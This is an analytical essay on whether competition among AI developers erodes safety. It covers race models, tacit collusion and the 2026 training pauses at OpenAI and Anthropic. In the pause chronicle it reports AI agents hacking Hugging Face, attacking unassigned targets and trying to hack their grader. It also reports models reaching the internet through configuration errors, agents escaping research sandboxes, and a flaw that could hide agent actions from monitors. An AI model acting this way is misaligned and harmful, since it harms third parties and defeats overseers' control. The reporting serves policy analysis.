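With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each picks 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks with safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable one wins and its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Suppose the top two have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and *e* is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3 because the second team could at most tie, even if it dropped all its precautions. Adding a third team at 0.4 changes nothing, but adding one at 0.8 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.1. Extra teams are dangerous here only because they make a close competitor more likely.

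The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk as much as removing three of them. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

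The last column is closest to the situation in 2026, since developers can see from public benchmarks roughly how advanced their rivals are. The assumption of a single race with one winner fits worst, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release one model after another and none has won for good.

Teams in a single race also have no chance to bargain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates each team's expected payoff as *S*/*n* + (1 − *e*)*S*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *S* is the winner's average safety. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with *e* and μ at 1, *S* is 1/3 and each team expects 1/6. If both took full precautions, each would expect 1/2. Both would gain from agreeing to do so, but neither could enforce the agreement.

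### Races that last for years

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers racing through a longer period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

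The number of developers matters through what Gan calls the hurdle. This is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. For *N* racing developers the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because each has more rivals to take the prize from. Under a common rule for everyone the hurdle is only *r*.

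| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The probabilities are therefore not forecasts, and the differences between rows are more useful. Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and binding all three to one rule lowers it by 69.

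Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure is greatest with three developers, and developers may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, the most Gan tried.

One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Whether its rivals slow down too depends partly on how many there are. Gan finds that when one developer slows down slightly, the others do too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer has at stake apart from the prize, where *N* is the number of developers. That multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. So with two developers, a slight slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down somewhat, but with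 five it probably makes the others speed up.

Rivalry can also keep companies in a race they expect to be harmful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above some number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

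Two developers can still race flat out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster, λ, in a race that starts level with safety:

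- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a pace that stays level with safety.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can sustain itself and all-out racing can't.

With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so progress on alignment makes restraint easier to sustain. Between the cutoffs, the same two firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

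Secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. At intermediate risk, firms that see each other's models only after a delay can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short, because a firm that cheats could otherwise build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour embedded evaluators, who can track unreleased models. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches a similar result for a race in which firms decide when to stop for good. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or each doubts that the other is rational, both may race until disaster.

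This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. The difference is whether the players can respond to each other. In a single race, learning that a rival is close behind only makes a team more willing to take risks. In a race that lasts for years, a developer that can see a rival cheating can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating.

### How many firms can keep an agreement?

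Economists have studied the same problem for companies that want to keep prices high without an explicit deal. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) starts with *n* identical firms that sell the same product and compete in every period. If they all keep the price high, they share a profit of 1, so each earns 1/*n* per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1 in that period, but a price war follows and nobody earns anything afterwards.

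Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to the high price is worth 1/*n* + δ/*n* + δ²/*n* and so on, which adds up to 1/(*n*(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth 1. The firms therefore cooperate only if

δ ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Firms | Lowest weight on the future that sustains cooperation | Equivalent interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
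| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

Cooperation is harder to sustain in a large group because each member gets a smaller share from cooperating and gains more by cheating. Taken at face value, though, the thresholds are easy to meet. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year gives next year's profits a weight of 0.91, which is enough to sustain cooperation among eleven firms if they catch cheating within a year.

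AI developers may care much less about the future than that. If each one thinks there is a 40% chance every year that somebody wins the race for good, the weight it places on the future falls to about 0.55, which is enough for two developers but not for three.

Other complications can make two firms as hard to hold together as three. According to the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues, the threshold for two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.67 in each of these cases:

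- There is an even chance in every period that a newcomer enters and competes the profits away.
- The smaller firm has only a third of the market.
- Firms can't see each other's prices, and a quarter of the time a firm loses its sales through bad luck that looks just like cheating.

All three resemble the position of AI developers. Followers arrive within months, and the leaders are unequal. When a rival releases a surprisingly good model, its competitors can't easily tell whether it skipped a safety step or had a better idea. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as cheating, which is harder for safety than for prices.

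The size of the reward and the punishment carries over less well from price competition to AI safety. A firm that undercuts its rivals by a cent takes every customer, but a developer that skips three weeks of testing takes only a few. The punishment is also milder, because a price war wipes out profits, while developers who have all stopped using a safety method might earn nearly as much as before.

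Suppose two developers each earn 50 a year while both use a safety method. If one skips it, that developer earns 60 until the other notices, and then both skip it. If accidents put off some customers and each developer's earnings fall to 45, cooperation requires each to put a weight of at least (60 − 50)/(60 − 45), or 0.67, on future earnings relative to present ones. If earnings fall only to 49, the weight must be at least 0.91. If customers never notice the difference, each still earns 50 and no weight is high enough, so only the developers' own fear of a disaster can keep them using the method.

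### The lead as a budget

These models suggest that a careful developer should look at the size of its lead as well as the number of its rivals. Its lead over the nearest developer that *doesn't* use a method has to exceed the delay the method causes. This rule is close to Armstrong and colleagues' result that, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity.

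At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a method that lowers a model's score by 4 points sets its developer back about three months. The table compares this delay with the gaps measured in 2026.

| Who uses the method | Nearest developer that doesn't | Gap | Gap in ECI points | Room for a 4-point method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic alone | The other one | about 7 weeks | 2 | No |
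| OpenAI and Anthropic, in August | Google, Moonshot and Alibaba | 5.3 months | 6.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, in October | Google | at most 10 weeks | at most 2.9 | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The best followers | 4 to 10 months | 5 to 12.5 | Yes |

The method is feasible for the three leaders together but not for one alone. Whether two are enough depends on the month, since Google's return to the frontier in the autumn more than halved the margin that OpenAI and Anthropic had in August. Any agreement therefore has to cover whichever developers are close at the time and admit a company that catches up.

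Seven weeks is a median, and a leader sometimes has much longer. After Claude Fable 5.2's eight-point jump in November, Anthropic could have given up 4 points to adopt a method on its own if its rivals had needed six months to catch up, but it couldn't have known in advance how long they would take.

The budget also has to cover everything a developer does for safety. If the followers are four months behind, one 4-point method leaves less than a month to hold a model back for outside testing. A second 4-point method fits only if the followers are more than six months behind.

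A recurring slowdown uses up the lead faster. Suppose the method slows the leader's progress from 15 points a year to 11, while the followers keep their full pace. A 5-point lead would be gone in 15 months, and a 12.5-point lead would last about three years.

A shared budget gives each leader a reason to cheat. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the 4-point method, any one of them can gain about three months on the other two by dropping it. The followers' lag determines how long a delay the three could accept together, and the conditions for cooperation determine whether they would keep using the method.

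### One careless developer may be enough

A lead protects a developer's market share, but a careless follower can still endanger everyone. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. If every developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be 6% with three developers and 29% with seventeen. On this objection, the number of developers that can reach a dangerous level at all is what matters, and that number will keep growing as the compute needed for any fixed capability falls.

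The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that alignment methods must be cheap. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger, or would welcome unaligned AI, may skip even a free method. Making a method cheaper wins over only the developers who skip it because of the cost, and nobody has measured what share of careless developers they make up. If cost deters most of them, researchers are right to insist on cheap methods. If it deters few, the remedy is to keep dangerous capabilities from careless developers, for example by controlling chips or not publishing weights.

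The leading developers are the first to face any danger that comes with a new capability, so their precautions determine how that first encounter goes. Everyone else can use the time before other developers catch up to prepare. That time helps with software flaws, which people can patch, but much less with a system that escapes control, because a follower's system could do that at any later date.

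### Two close rivals may be enough

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines an unsafe development race with just two teams. Even if both understand the danger, each may move resources from safety to capability to beat the other. The models mostly agree that having few developers at the frontier doesn't remove the pressure to cut corners. In the examples from *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% or 67% chance of disaster, and in Gan's model, two developers face a 53% chance.

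But pressure alone isn't enough to support the selection argument, which claims that careless developers displace careful ones. Two rivals under pressure can both use the method without either being displaced, provided each believes the other will use it too. Twenty developers could do the same in principle, but it would be much harder to prevent or notice one of them defecting.

Competition doesn't always push companies to hurry, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that some firms wait too long to deploy AI because they would rather let a rival find the problems first. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. If so, distillation may add to the pressure to deploy early by making followers' models more like the leaders'.

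In a two-company arrangement, the company that is behind is probably the more likely to stop cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who lagged their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also based their choices on what the opponent had done before. The participants were playing a simplified game, so the result may not hold for company boards, but it matches the theory that a firm with a smaller share needs more patience to cooperate. A tacit understanding between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be most likely to break down just after one of them pulled well ahead, as Anthropic did in November.

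## Have the leading developers held back together?

Three leaders could in principle adopt a costly safety method together without falling behind their followers. According to the selection argument, they won't, because competition puts whoever slows down at a disadvantage. If that is already happening, a developer that slowed down for safety should have lost ground to its rivals or dropped the practice. Until early 2026, the leading developers mostly declined to slow down, or loosened the rules that might have made them do so. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to pause parts of their training, but neither did so under an agreement with a rival.

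### A letter and two rulebooks

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer agreed. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later.

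OpenAI's rivals spent the months after the letter trying to catch up rather than pausing, even though no model passed GPT-4 on the ECI until February 2024.

Competition may not fully explain the refusal. Amodei, who was running one of the companies that the signatories wanted to stop, wrote in September 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

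OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, the clause lets one developer's carelessness lead a more careful one to loosen its precautions, which is the mechanism the selection argument describes. But OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its account of its first pause, in August 2026, and all the changes it announced then made its safeguards stricter.

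Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It dropped that pledge in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

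The policy still requires Anthropic to delay when it is ahead. A LessWrong essay, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, imagines the company deciding that its next model is too dangerous while it holds a two-month lead, and concludes that the policy's appendix would require a delay. Anthropic has therefore come close to letting the size of its lead determine how long it would delay for safety.

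Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. People inside the company also thought that some of the old requirements distorted its safety work, so competition wasn't the only reason for the change. It is still the clearest case so far of a developer giving up a commitment because of its rivals. But Anthropic gave up a promise to pause; it had not started a pause and found it too hard to sustain.

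### The pauses of summer 2026

By June Anthropic was offering to slow down if its rivals did too. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. According to Fudan University's summary of the reasoning behind such a proposal, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would therefore have to stop under the same conditions and submit to verification.

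In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies agreed in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask their employers to slow down in the meantime.

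The first pauses had a more immediate cause. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that graded them. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" cyber level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the attack, the company halted any research job in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each one before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and that run was still on hold when the post came out on 18 August.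 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, without giving a total. Its new monitoring system checks what models do during training and testing, and alerts staff who can stop a run. OpenAI estimates that the system takes up roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights).

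If monitoring added 20% to all of OpenAI's computing, and the company's compute grew 4.6-fold a year like that of the largest training runs, the delay would be roughly ln 1.2/ln 4.6 years, or about six weeks. The true delay is smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of the company's work. Even six weeks is slightly less than the median lead of a record-holding model, so a leading developer can probably adopt this safeguard alone without losing its lead.

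Anthropic was slowing down at about the same time, also because of its own incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards, reached real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. AISI reported another case from its own testing in early August.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped building new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after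 Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 31 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. For part of that month, both leading companies were holding back, but the public knew about only OpenAI's pauses. This makes a tacit agreement less likely, because each side would have had to see the other's restraint in order to reward it. The pauses suggest that neither company needed a promise from the other to stop for a few weeks.

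*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler added that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so any of them could still overtake. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

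### September's calls for a common slowdown

News emerged on 11 September that Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories at an OpenAI staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face might do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

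Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would provide more time while letting developers keep their commercial advantage and America keep its lead.

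The answers came quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours in which the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. They endorsed it to different degrees:

- Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He said the shift would have a cost but was worth it to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports.
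- Musk posted that Amodei was right, but made no comparable commitment in that post.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed in July a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed it.
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model as his example.

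Zuckerberg's answer is the most awkward for Amodei's plan because it implies that each company can decide for itself when to wait. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with the call to slow down. The Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that Nvidia sells the chips, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

The second step also has a legal problem, because the authorities might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel if they make it among themselves. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Antitrust law restricts collusion because collusion usually hurts customers, but it may also obstruct an agreement meant to protect them.

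OpenAI paused again eight days after Amodei's essay. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which the company then closed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause.

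On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Its commitments may help with verification, but they don't limit how fast anyone trains models. That may be why Nvidia could sign it even though its chief executive opposed slowing down, and why Trump could sponsor it despite doubting the case for a slowdown.

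### What has happened since October

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Still, rivals learn more from a report like this than from a company's description of its own safeguards.

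Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is the most informative of the pauses because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it started. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, though smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

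Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus, which Tech Trenches quotes, that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second one. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage and that they had decided on it without knowing what standards their rivals were keeping. They asked for shared standards and for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under their scheme, a developer would have to prove its safeguards before moving up to the next level of capability.

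This scheme needs a common measure of capability, and the companies don't have one. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that labs calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not specify the government's role or any penalty for breaking the rules. Amodei asks Congress for a regulator and the power to block dangerous models, because he thinks only a law can make everyone comply.

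Altman, Amodei and their employees are therefore making much the same case as the selection argument. They say that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, and that a common rule would remove it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged this disadvantage. They have kept pausing anyway, which the argument doesn't predict, at least when the disadvantage is this small.

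### Did anyone gain from the pauses?

The table compares the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have described with the progress the frontier normally makes in the same time, at about 15 ECI points a year. The last column probably overstates the progress lost in each week, because other research continued during the pauses.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it, by its own account | ECI points at the usual pace |
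|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber ability | 0.6 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Claude's access to outside systems | 0.3 per week |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reaching the internet | 0.5 |
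| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | No incident | At least 1.7 |

The ECI can't detect losses this small. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone was 6.5 points wide, so the absence of a visible penalty is weak evidence, as a visible one would be.

The rankings show no obvious penalty for pausing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its summer pauses, and took first place on the index. Google did best that autumn among the companies not known to have paused training. It returned to the frontier by late October, but it must have begun training Gemini 4 before most of the pauses. OpenAI lost first place in November to Anthropic, which had also slowed down in the summer and was already delaying its next model. The selection argument would have had better support if OpenAI had lost first place to a company that hadn't slowed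 down.

Sales are even less informative. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed US$40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are even roughly right, revenue grew through both pauses. OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September, because existing customers' use of Astra was straining its supply of chips. But customers were buying models that OpenAI had already trained, so a pause in training could take months to affect sales.

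Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the November delay, according to UA.News. The company joined a major stock index that day and a brokerage recommended the shares, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. If the delay runs past January, its effect might not appear until the second half of 2027.

The bigger weakness of this evidence is that three of the four pauses followed the companies' own accidents. A company whose AI agents are breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop and fix the problem, even if it cares nothing about long-term risk. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Pauses of a few weeks after such accidents are weak evidence that developers would accept a lasting disadvantage for the sake of alignment. They show only that a leading developer can stop briefly despite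 competition.

Slowing down may even suit the leaders financially. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that because each new generation of models costs more, investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies aren't spending billions on an endless race. On that view, a common slowdown would resemble an agreement among companies to limit output. It would be easier to keep than one that required a sacrifice, but the companies would also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

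Amodei thinks another kind of competition favours careful developers. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "race to the top", and says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei gives no figures, and one would expect a company to tell this kind of story about itself. But it identifies a gap in step 4 of the selection argument, which assumes that money and influence flow to the careless developer, because skilled staff may go to the careful one. The 1,386 signatures, and the resignations at both companies in 2026, show that many skilled staff care how fast their employers move.

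### Who was missing

OpenAI and Anthropic made all four pauses in the table, and all six signatories of the White House accord are American. Chinese developers kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the month in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first pauses, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in mid-November, when Anthropic would otherwise have been pre-training its next model. Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by more points in November than in July.

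A voluntary American agreement also can't bind people who download open-weight models. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, signed the accord, but the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. After Trump met Xi in September, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, and encouraged further cooperation. That could eventually lead to something like Amodei's third step, but reporting incidents is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to train more slowly.

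A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months that Amodei gives as America's usual maximum lead over China. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, agrees that the lead is short but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no American lead could cover. Unlike Amodei, he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown with it. If the talks failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

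Amodei's own figures partly support Lifland's conclusion. In his September essay, he hoped that slowing down would give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The six-to-twelve-month lead over China would provide at most one extra year, and only if the American developers used all of it.
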